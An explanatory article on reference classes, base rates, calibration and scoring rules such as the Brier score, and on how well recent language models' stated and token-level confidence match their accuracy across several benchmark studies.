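# Reference-class reasoning and evidence-proportional confidence in language models

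## What are reference classes, and when does confidence match the evidence?

Reference-class reasoning means judging a single case by what happened in similar cases. An insurer can set a sensible premium for a driver it has never met because it knows how often drivers of that age in that town make a claim. The group of comparable cases is the *reference class*, and the frequency of the outcome within the group is the *base rate*. Evidence-proportional confidence is the related ideal of believing a claim as firmly as the evidence warrants. Both ideas matter for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people now ask these programs whether a treatment works or a business plan is realistic, and the fluency of an answer doesn't show how much evidence supports it.

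### Reference classes and base rates

Logicians call the basic argument the statistical syllogism. It has two premises and a conclusion:

- A share *x* of all Fs are G.
- This is an F.
- So the probability that this is G is *x*.

Reference-class reasoning can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, unlike valid deductive reasoning. Suppose 99% of foggy flights on some route (the reference class, F) land safely (the outcome, G). A passenger who counts on a safe landing will still be wrong about once in a hundred foggy flights.

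Suppose someone wants to estimate the risk that a particular aircraft will crash. They could use the crash rate for all aircraft, for aircraft of the same make, or for aircraft that its airline has flown in the last ten years. The aircraft belongs to all three groups, but their crash rates differ, so the same form of argument gives different estimates from true premises. Choosing among the groups is hard.

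A new fact about a case often matters because it places the case in a narrower reference class. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a course text on forecasting, considers whether Joe Biden, as of November 2021, would still be president of the United States three years later. By the text's count, 49 of 58 presidential terms had been completed, which gives a base rate of 84%. But Biden had already served 288 days. Excluding the five presidents who had left office by that point in their terms raises the base rate to 49 of 53, or 92%.

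Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that, roughly speaking, every probability comes from reducing a situation to a few features and then applying a rule that turns those features into a number. One of Höltgen's examples is the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The number presumably came from statistics on women with a particular genetic mutation, so the doctors had reduced her to one feature and looked up a frequency. If they had sorted patients by other features, they would have reached a different number. On this view, the 87% describes Jolie *as a member of a class*, and we need to know which class it was to judge the figure.

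Psychologists call reference-class reasoning the outside view. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished a forecaster's knowledge of a particular case from knowledge of outcomes in similar cases, and argued that people rely on the particulars even when these are scanty and unreliable. Planners, for instance, think through the steps of their own project and underestimate how long it will take. Kahneman and Tversky proposed asking how long similar projects usually take, then adjusting the initial estimate towards that average. The size of the adjustment depends on how well such impressions have predicted outcomes in the past. If a publisher's first impressions of manuscripts have never predicted sales, the best forecast for every book is the class average.

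The blog post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints an account, which Kahneman later published with Dan Lovallo, of his time on a team writing a school curriculum. In 1976 the team members wrote down guesses of how much longer the work would take, ranging from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert about comparable teams. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the others had needed seven to ten years. The project took about eight years. The expert evidently knew the base rate when guessing but didn't use it, so knowing a base rate and applying it are separate abilities.

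### Calibration and its measures

A single outcome can't show whether a probability was right. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, 70% may still have been the best estimate. But we can check many forecasts together. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the claims they give a 70% chance turn out true about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

Höltgen writes the condition as a sum. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability given to event *i*, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Predictions are calibrated on a set of events when

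$$\sum_i p_i = \sum_i y_i$$

so that the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. The more common definition applies this test separately at each level of confidence. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), a study of networks that sort inputs into classes, perfect calibration means that

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

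With a finite number of answers nobody can verify this exactly, because few answers share precisely the same confidence. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins, say 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on, and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, with each bin counting in proportion to the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

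Here *n* is the number of answers, *B*ₘ is the group of answers in bin *m*, acc is the share of them that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. For example, a model might give 60 answers at 90% confidence, with 45 correct, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, with 26 correct. The gaps are 15 points (90 against 75) and 5 points (60 against 65), so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. The formula uses the size of each gap but not its sign, so the score doesn't show that this model is overconfident at 90% and slightly underconfident at 60%.

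Höltgen argues that calibration matters because it lets people foresee totals. Someone who places the same bet a hundred times at a calibrated 60% can count on winning about sixty, without knowing which sixty. This argument depends on equal stakes. Where stakes differ, the probabilities need to be calibrated within each group of cases that matter equally, and Höltgen proves that under this condition the policy with the higher expected benefit also brings the higher total. Good calibration across all cases can hide poor calibration within a group. For example, a model might state 80% confidence in fifty trivia answers, all correct, and in fifty answers about drug doses, of which thirty are correct. Its calibration is perfect across the hundred answers, but only 60% of the dose answers are correct, so a nurse who relied on its stated confidence would be badly misled.

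The *Brier score* avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The score goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that the marking schemes of the day tempted forecasters to hedge, or to announce something other than what they expected. Under the squared score, honesty pays. If a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is *q* and announces *p*, the score to expect is

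$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on the announcement, and the term before it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

Expected calibration error lacks this property, and the gap is easy to exploit. Consider a town where it rains on 30% of days and a forecaster who says "30%" every morning. Rain follows on 30% of the days with that forecast, so calibration is perfect and the expected calibration error is 0. Yet this forecaster has ignored the clouds, the pressure and the season, and gives the same number before a storm as in the middle of a dry spell. The Brier score does register the difference. In Brier's own illustration rain fell on three of ten occasions. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21, while the actual forecaster, who raised and lowered the probability from one occasion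 to the next, scored about 0.10. (Brier's formula adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so the figures in the original are twice as large.)

*Calibeating* (2022) gives a starker pair of forecasters. Rain falls every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is right each time, while the other stays at or very near 50%. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 1/4. The scores differ because the Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a *refinement* part, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among occasions that received the same forecast. For the forecaster who always says 30%, the calibration part is 0, so the whole score is the refinement part, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

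The same objection applies to tests of language models. A model that answers 80% of a test correctly and states 80% confidence in every answer would have no calibration error, but its confidence would not help users tell which answers to doubt. So low calibration error alone is weak evidence that a model's confidence depends on the particular question.

### Weight of evidence

Even a forecast that does well on both counts can leave out how much evidence went into it. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion, which depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, from its *weight*, which depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. A new piece of relevant evidence may raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always adds weight.

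Keynes illustrated the point with two urns. One holds black and white balls in equal numbers. The other holds them in an unknown proportion, and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing white is one half for both urns, but the evidence behind it has more weight for the urn with known contents. If someone drew several white balls in a row, putting each back after the draw, they would have good reason to raise the probability of white for the second urn but not for the first.

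Suppose one treatment has succeeded in 3 of 4 trials and another in 300 of 400, so both have succeeded 75% of the time. Suppose also that before the trials every success rate from 0 to 1 was considered equally likely. This belief, held before seeing the evidence, is called a uniform *prior*. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, combines the prior with the trial results to give a *posterior*, which is what one should believe afterwards. After *k* successes in *n* trials, the posterior mean *m* is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), known as Laplace's formula, and the posterior standard deviation is the square root of *m*(1 − *m*)/(*n* + 3).

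| Record | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Posterior mean after five more trials, all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 0.667 | 0.18 | 0.364 |
| 300 of 400 | 0.749 | 0.02 | 0.740 |

Four trials are too few to move the estimate far from the prior's average of 0.5, so the mean reaches only 0.667. They also leave a wide range of success rates plausible, and five more failures would reverse the conclusion about the first treatment but barely change the conclusion about the second.

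The uniform prior is convenient but sometimes a poor choice. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* points out that it gives a 50% probability to an event that has had no chance to happen yet, so the first American president would have had an even chance of resigning. A base rate from a suitable reference class is usually a better starting point. If most treatments of a certain kind fail, the estimated success rate after 3 successes in 4 should be well below the 0.667 that the uniform prior gives, whereas 300 in 400 would outweigh almost any reasonable prior.

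The standard deviation measures weight well in examples like this one, but Keynes warns in *A Treatise on Probability* against making this a general rule. Suppose the data first allow any value from 5 to 9, and further data then rule out 6 and 7. There is now more evidence, but the standard deviation may well have grown. Keynes also held that weight increases when we can move to a narrower reference class within the original one. A narrower class makes the estimate more relevant to the case at hand, but it usually has fewer recorded cases, which makes the estimate less statistically reliable. Keynes was unsure whether weight had much practical importance. Its clearest use is probably in deciding whether to look for more evidence before acting, though he could find no principle for when to stop looking.

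Psychologists have used the word a little differently. In *Decision Under Conflict*, Tversky (1990) describes experiments he ran with Dale Griffin, which they published in 1992. They contrasted the *strength* of evidence, such as the warmth of a letter of recommendation, with its *weight*, such as the credibility of the person who wrote it. In one experiment, 16 Stanford students considered a coin that lands on one side three times out of five when spun, but they did not know which side. They saw the results of various series of spins and judged how likely the coin was to favour heads.

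By Bayes' rule, the correct probability in this task depends only on the surplus of heads over tails. Five heads in five spins and 19 heads in 33 spins both leave a surplus of five, so both give a probability of 88%. The students' median answers were 92.5% for the short series and 60% for the long one. Over all twelve series, the proportion of heads influenced their answers nearly six times as much as the number of spins did, although Bayes' rule gives the two equal influence. Sixteen students is a small group, but Tversky reports that the results agree with earlier work. The pattern also reconciles two findings that had seemed to conflict: people are overconfident when a small sample looks striking and underconfident when a large sample looks unremarkable. The number of spins changes the correct probability in this task, whereas Keynes's weight can grow while the probability stays the same.

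For confidence to be proportional to evidence, it has to rise when evidence supports a claim and fall when evidence counts against it. It should also change by the right amount. In the coin experiment, every median answer was on the correct side of 50%, but many were far from the correct figure. Finally, it should come with some indication of how firm the estimate is, such as a range or the number of trials, because "75%" alone doesn't show whether the estimate is based on 4 trials or 400.

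### Reading confidence from a language model

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This procedure doesn't require a separate estimate of whether the finished sentence is true, so researchers have to choose where to look for a model's confidence. They mostly look in three places.

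The most direct method is to ask the model how confident it is. *Stated confidence* is whatever the model writes about its own certainty, as a number ("73%") or in words such as "probably". Many papers call it verbalized confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) treats numbers and hedging words as separate signals, and maps each hedge to a distribution of probabilities to compare it with the other signals. Stated confidence is available from any chatbot and is what users see. However, the number is itself generated text, and its calibration depends on the wording of the prompt, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes.

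*Token probability* comes from the output layer. In a multiple-choice test, the researcher stops the model where the answer belongs and reads the probability of each option's letter. If "B" has a probability of 0.8, that is the model's confidence in B. Longer answers are harder to score because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Long sentences therefore get low probabilities even when they are true, and the probability of a single fact is split among all the ways of wording it. Token probability can also be combined with stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lets the model begin to write a confidence value, "0.", and reads the probability of each possible next digit. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so 7 counts as 0.75. If the digits 7, 8 and 9 have probabilities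 of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the confidence is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.82, whereas the written text would have shown only one of the digits.

To measure *sampling agreement*, a researcher asks the model the same question many times and counts how often the same answer comes back. If fifteen of twenty answers match, the confidence is 75%. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it multiplies the computation, and someone has to decide when two differently worded answers are the same. *Confidence over Time* (2026) describes one solution in its overview of the field, which is to group the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. The overview also lists a family of methods that estimate confidence from the activity inside the network.

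These methods do not all measure the same thing. A model asked twenty times whether the next roll of a fair die will be a six should answer "no" every time. Sampling agreement would be 100%, but the probability that "no" is correct is five in six. Agreement measures how consistently the model gives an answer, which in a case like this differs from how likely the answer is to be right. Each method also yields a single number, so none of them by itself distinguishes the treatment with 4 trials from the treatment with 400.

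Training can also make the measures differ. Developers further train a model that has learned to predict text to be a helpful assistant, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, this further training may worsen the calibration of token probabilities, and asking the model to state its confidence as a number can then give a better calibrated measure.

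## How well calibrated are current models about their own answers?

The first studies of language models' calibration were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic's models and found that the largest gave well-calibrated token probabilities on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems, and it remained fairly well calibrated on kinds of problem left out of the training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), however, GPT-4 was well calibrated when it had only learned to predict text, but clearly worse after further training as an assistant. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues found that the confidence assistants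 such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 stated when asked was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities.

Xiong and colleagues, however, found in 2023 that stated confidence was often too high, though less so in more capable models. All these papers studied models that developers have long since replaced, so we need newer evidence to judge current ones.

### The hard-easy effect

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, covering eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which limits the freedom to pick flattering results afterwards. Five of the models were reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer: OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The other six were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Haiku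 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

On the multiple-choice tests, each model reasoned briefly, chose an answer and gave a probability for every option. Michael and colleagues report that, overall, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and got 79% right. The paper's detailed results, with every question counted equally, show 81% confidence and 72% accuracy, the same nine-point gap.

Errors in both directions partly cancel out in that average. The table shows means over the eleven models for five of the six question sets. In the sixth, LifeEval, models predict ages at death.

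| Question set | Task | Correct | Stated confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law-school admission test | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer, about half of them false | 52% | 69% | +17 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false general knowledge | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension from a college admission test | 94% | 82% | −12 |

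On the two easiest sets, every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was underconfident. The logic puzzles were easy for some models and hard for others, which their average obscures. Four models solved about 96% of them and stated 94% confidence, while the other seven solved only 37% but still stated 78%. This set is small, however, with only 86 puzzles left after Michael and colleagues dropped every question on which any model gave an unusable response.

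In HaluEval, unlike the rest, the models judged answers they had not written. The prompt presented each answer as the model's own earlier one, and the model rated the chance that it was correct. Claude Sonnet 4 gave an average of 96% and o3 gave 54%, which is close to the share that were actually correct. These ratings may therefore partly reflect a tendency to stand by an answer, which isn't quite the same as overconfidence about one's own work.

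Overconfidence grows as questions get harder and turns into underconfidence when they are easy. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff documented it in people in 1977. Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation, regression to the mean. A question's difficulty affects accuracy directly, but it affects confidence only through an imperfect impression of how hard the question is, so confidence varies less than accuracy and stays closer to the middle.

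Suppose that half the questions on a test are easy for a model, which gets 90% of them right, and half are hard, so that it gets 50% right. Suppose also that the model judges a question's difficulty correctly three times in four. Three quarters of the questions that seem easy really are, so the model gets 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% of them right. Among those that seem hard, it gets 60% right. If the model states 80% confidence on the questions that seem easy and 60% on those that seem hard, it is perfectly calibrated.

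Sorting the same answers by the questions' actual difficulty makes the model appear overconfident by 15 points on hard questions and underconfident by 15 on easy ones, even though it is well calibrated on the test as a whole. A quarter of the hard questions seemed easy to the model, so its average confidence on hard questions is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 80% = 65%, but its accuracy is 50%. On easy questions, its average confidence is 75% and its accuracy is 90%. Both gaps would vanish if the model judged difficulty perfectly, and would grow to 20 points if its judgments of difficulty were useless.

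So a hard-easy effect doesn't by itself show that a model exaggerates. The effect also makes a figure such as "nine points overconfident" depend heavily on the questions. A test with only the hard questions in the example would show 15 points of overconfidence, and one with only the easy questions would show underconfidence. Michael and colleagues accept that their overall figure partly reflects the difficulty of their tests. They doubt that difficulty explains all of it, because any fallible judge also lacks some relevant knowledge without knowing it. The BoolQ result gives them some support, since ten of the eleven models were overconfident on questions that were not especially hard.

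### Newer models

Several groups have since tested later models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 200 unpublished four-choice questions. A quarter of the questions were about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter required exact calculation, and another had particular words from well-known books as answers. The rest were about practically unknowable facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

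The main measure was the Brier score. Someone who guesses at random among four options and honestly states 25% can expect 0.1875.

| Respondent | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guessing at 25% | 0.1875 |
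| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

The best models matched the human, a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident in all four categories. But five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing, and the worst, Flash-Lite, was among the newest. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence near 25% or above 80%, and it was badly overconfident about the physical situations and the words from books. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. More reasoning also seemed to help, at least up to a point, though GPT-5 did no better at high effort than at the standard setting.

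Some OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models refused many of the questions about books, mostly on copyright grounds. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence, so those models' scores partly reflect their refusals.

Models appear less well calibrated on much harder questions. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety assembled Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Models state a confidence with each answer, and the organisers compute a calibration error from the gap between confidence and accuracy in each confidence bin. They square the gaps, average them and take the square root, so large gaps count for more than in the expected calibration error.

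When *Humanity's Last Exam* came out, every model tested got less than 10% right, with a calibration error above 80 points. In August 2025, the top entry on Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam got 25% right, with an error of 50 points. In the September 2026 update of Scale Labs' page, which continues that leaderboard, the top entry got 55% right, with an error of 39 points.

The hard-easy effect predicts an improvement of this kind, since the questions became easier for the models. The original figures were also high partly because the organisers accepted a question only if several leading models of the time had failed it, which favours questions with a tempting wrong answer. Models with similar accuracy can still differ greatly in how far a user should trust their stated confidence. The second and third entries on the newer leaderboard both got about 46% of the questions right, but one had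 a calibration error of 20 and the other 51.

For the models of late 2026, the best evidence comes from tests that penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall from a company that compares AI models, rewards right answers, deducts for wrong ones and gives nothing for declining to answer. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, then answering with a probability *p* of being right brings an expected

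$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

points, which is positive only when *p* exceeds one half. The best policy is to answer when one is more likely right than wrong. The test therefore checks a model's confidence around one threshold, and does not show whether a stated 90% means 90%.

In October 2026 Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, led with a net score of 67 and answered 79% of questions correctly. Those figures imply that it answered about 12% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. So when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than not. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, 4%.

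This rate is an imperfect measure of calibration. A model that always declined would have a rate of zero, and a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, came third with 8%. A perfectly calibrated model that answers whenever its chance of being right exceeds one half will still be wrong fairly often. On an older set of questions, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* with a net score of 44, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. The newer set leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so easier questions can't explain Fable 5.2's higher score.

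Progress from one release to the next is uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, compares that model with the earlier Mythos 5 on factual questions answered without reference material. The newer model declined less often and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error, so it had not become better at choosing when to answer.

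*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies models that judge whether a text is faithful to its source. It reports that the verdicts of newer commercial models match their stated confidence better than those of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did. This is an improvement in consistency, and a model whose verdicts match its stated confidence can still be wrong.

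### How the result depends on the method

All these figures depend on how researchers obtain the confidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) examined this in small open models with one to eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Such models run on laptops and phones and are much weaker than the leading ones. They tested five versions of the prompt on each of five benchmarks. They read token probabilities from a request limited to one token of output, and asked for a stated confidence in a follow-up.

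The hardest benchmark was MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. The five main models answered 16 to 29% of the questions correctly, but their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Their token probabilities were also too high, but by much less.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, token probability | Calibration error, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
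| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |

On the same questions, Llama-3.2-3B's calibration looked fairly good when measured from token probabilities but terrible when measured by asking the model how confident it was. On the four easier benchmarks, the difference between the two measures was small or inconsistent in direction.

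Michael and colleagues compared the two measures for GPT-4o and the two Llama models and got a different result. The calibration errors were similar, with stated confidence slightly better calibrated, and the token probabilities tended to be higher than the stated figures. Part of the disagreement is probably due to the order of reasoning and answer, because their prompts asked for the reasoning first. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to follow, however poor the reasoning was, so its token probability is weak evidence of whether C is right. Michael and colleagues recognised this problem and moved the comparison to an appendix. Karmakar and Chatterjee avoided it by taking the token probability before any reasoning. The two studies also used different models and questions, and neither varied the order alone, so the effect of the order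 has not been measured.

Changing the scale had a smaller effect. Karmakar and Chatterjee first asked for confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1, then repeated the test asking for a percentage. All five models were still overconfident on MMLU-Pro, and for four of them the figures moved by less than 0.10. Models also use whichever scale they are given rather coarsely. On Michael and colleagues' reading-comprehension questions, ten of the eleven models gave a multiple of 5% in more than four answers out of five, while fewer than 1% of the token probabilities were multiples of 5%.

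The wording of a prompt can determine whether a model gives a readable confidence at all. Under one paraphrase, Mistral-7B almost never produced a number that software could read, doing so in only 0.2% of cases on a test of film-review sentiment. Under most other wordings it usually did. Averaging over the wordings would give 60 to 70% readable answers and hide the failure under that one paraphrase.

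Calibration compares confidence with accuracy, and accuracy is no more stable than confidence. When Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction away from the text in a news-sorting task, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell from 75% to 28%. Its confidence would also have had to fall by 47 percentage points for calibration to stay the same.

Measured calibration also depends on how researchers' software calculates confidence and scores answers. Suppose a model gives the letter B a probability of 0.4, the other answer letters 0.1 in total, and unrelated tokens such as "The" the remaining 0.5. Its confidence in B is 40% if the software uses the raw probability, and 80% if it counts only the answer letters. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that this choice changed the calibration error of a typical test by 0.149. They also found that their program looked for the answer only at the start of the response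 or of its last line, so when a prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, measured accuracy on a science test fell from between 71 and 90% to between 10 and 20%. A better scoring rule removed most of this drop, which would otherwise have made the models look very overconfident.

A difference of 0.1 between the token-based calibration errors in two papers may therefore come from the measurement alone. The very large gaps on hard questions are more credible because they persisted when the scale changed and appeared in all five models.

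### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Good calibration alone doesn't tell a user which answers to check, as the forecaster who always says 30% showed. Confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which researchers call *discrimination*. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

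Imagine two models that each answer 100 questions and get 60 right:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| More confident answers | 50 at 70%, of which 35 right | 60 at 95%, of which 54 right |
| Less confident answers | 50 at 50%, of which 25 right | 40 at 85%, of which 6 right |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.31 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Brier score | 0.23 | 0.30 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, while Model B is very overconfident about its lower-confidence answers. But B's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much better. Keeping only each model's more confident answers would leave 54 correct out of 60 (90%) from B and 35 out of 50 (70%) from A.

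B's fault is also easier to repair. Anyone with a record of its past answers could read its "95%" as 90% and its "85%" as 15%, which would reduce the calibration error to 0 and the Brier score to about 0.11. Relabelling wouldn't help A, because its two confidence levels already match how often it is right but aren't very informative. The repair works only while new questions resemble the old ones, because otherwise the hard-easy effect can make the record misleading.

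Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, make a similar point with a simulation of 100,000 questions whose difficulty varies evenly from trivial to impossible. A rule that always assigns 50% confidence has a calibration error of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50. A rule that assigns either 0% or 100% at random, with a higher chance of 100% on easier questions, has a calibration error of 0.33 but an AUROC of 0.67. A third rule assigns each question's true chance of a right answer, without using the answer actually given, and does well on both measures, with a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

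Neither measure fully tests the third rule, since a model can score well on both by knowing which *questions* are hard. A model asked for the capital of Australia might answer "Canberra" one time and "Sydney" another, and its confidence should differ between the two answers. Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence on eleven models, including GPT-4o. Most of the methods gave stable estimates when only the wording of the prompt or answer changed, as they should. But most also gave estimates that changed little when the meaning of the answer changed.

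The Brier score is sensitive to both calibration and discrimination, so ConfidenceBench allows a rough check on newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. Its actual score of 0.103 was better, so its confidence carried some information about which answers were right. The human volunteer got only 70.5% right, for which the same calculation gives 0.208, yet scored 0.105, so the volunteer was much better at seeing which answers to doubt. The four kinds of question made this easier, because some answers were obviously guesses, such as the colour of a distant kiosk. But if the volunteer had stated only their average success rate for each category, they would have scored 0.157, so much of the advantage came from judging individual questions.

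Users who see only a model's text can instead sample several answers and measure how often they agree. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with medical, scientific and general exam questions. Agreement among eight sampled answers reached a median AUROC of 0.71.

They then combined three other signals from only four samples: an estimate of whether the right answer was among the candidates, how closely the late part of the written reasoning resembled each candidate, and the model's stated confidence. Together these reached 0.78. Adding stated confidence to the other two signals measurably helped pick out the model's mistakes in only six of 18 combinations of models and tests.

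## Which reference class should a claim be judged by?

Every calibration figure is an average over a set of questions that somebody chose. With a different set, the same answer from the same model could look much more or much less reliable. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. An aircraft's estimated risk of crashing, for instance, depends on whether we compare it with all aircraft or only with its own make, and the data alone don't determine which class to use.

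*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the problem with a puzzle that goes back to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only ten of them paid. Ten attendees are former boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout there. The chance that he paid is 1% if we treat him as an attendee, 67% as a Canadian and 90% as a scout. Scouts and Canadians are both narrower classes than attendees, so we can set the 1% aside. But neither class contains the other, and nobody has statistics on Canadian scouts.

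(Taken literally, the figures do settle the matter. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so someone must count in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. The puzzle works if the figures are estimates, as they usually are in practice.)

### Rules for choosing a class

In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is sensible when one class lies inside another, as US presidents who have already served 288 days lie inside the class of all US presidents. But it can't be applied to Alfred, whose classes overlap without either containing the other. Reichenbach accepted this limit and held that we can't infer anything in such cases until we know more about the overlap.

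Reliability is also a matter of degree. An insurer who wants to know whether Alice will die within a year could compare her with past customers of the same age, sex, weight and medical history, but no past customer is exactly like her. Even ten yes-or-no features that each split the customers in half would divide 10,000 of them into groups of about ten, which is too few to estimate a death rate. The insurer therefore has to ignore some features, and the estimated rate depends on which ones.

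The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed in 1977 that a reference class should be *objectively homogeneous*, meaning that no further division of it would change the probability of the outcome. Roth and Tolbert recount an incident in which a reference class failed this requirement. The historian John Hope Franklin was a member of the Cosmos Club in Washington, where a white woman mistook him for an attendant and told him to bring her coat. Most of the attendants were black, as Franklin was, and few of the members were, so a guess from race alone might have been statistically reasonable. But all the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not, so dividing the class by clothing would have reduced the probability that he was an attendant to about zero.

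We could see at a glance that this class was mixed, but showing that a class is not mixed is much harder, because Salmon's requirement covers every possible division. In a finite sample, some divisions will show different rates by chance, and even dividing people by the last digit of their phone numbers can do this. The more divisions we try, the more data we need to tell chance from a real difference. Roth and Tolbert point out that nobody can find, or even verify, a homogeneous class with finite data.

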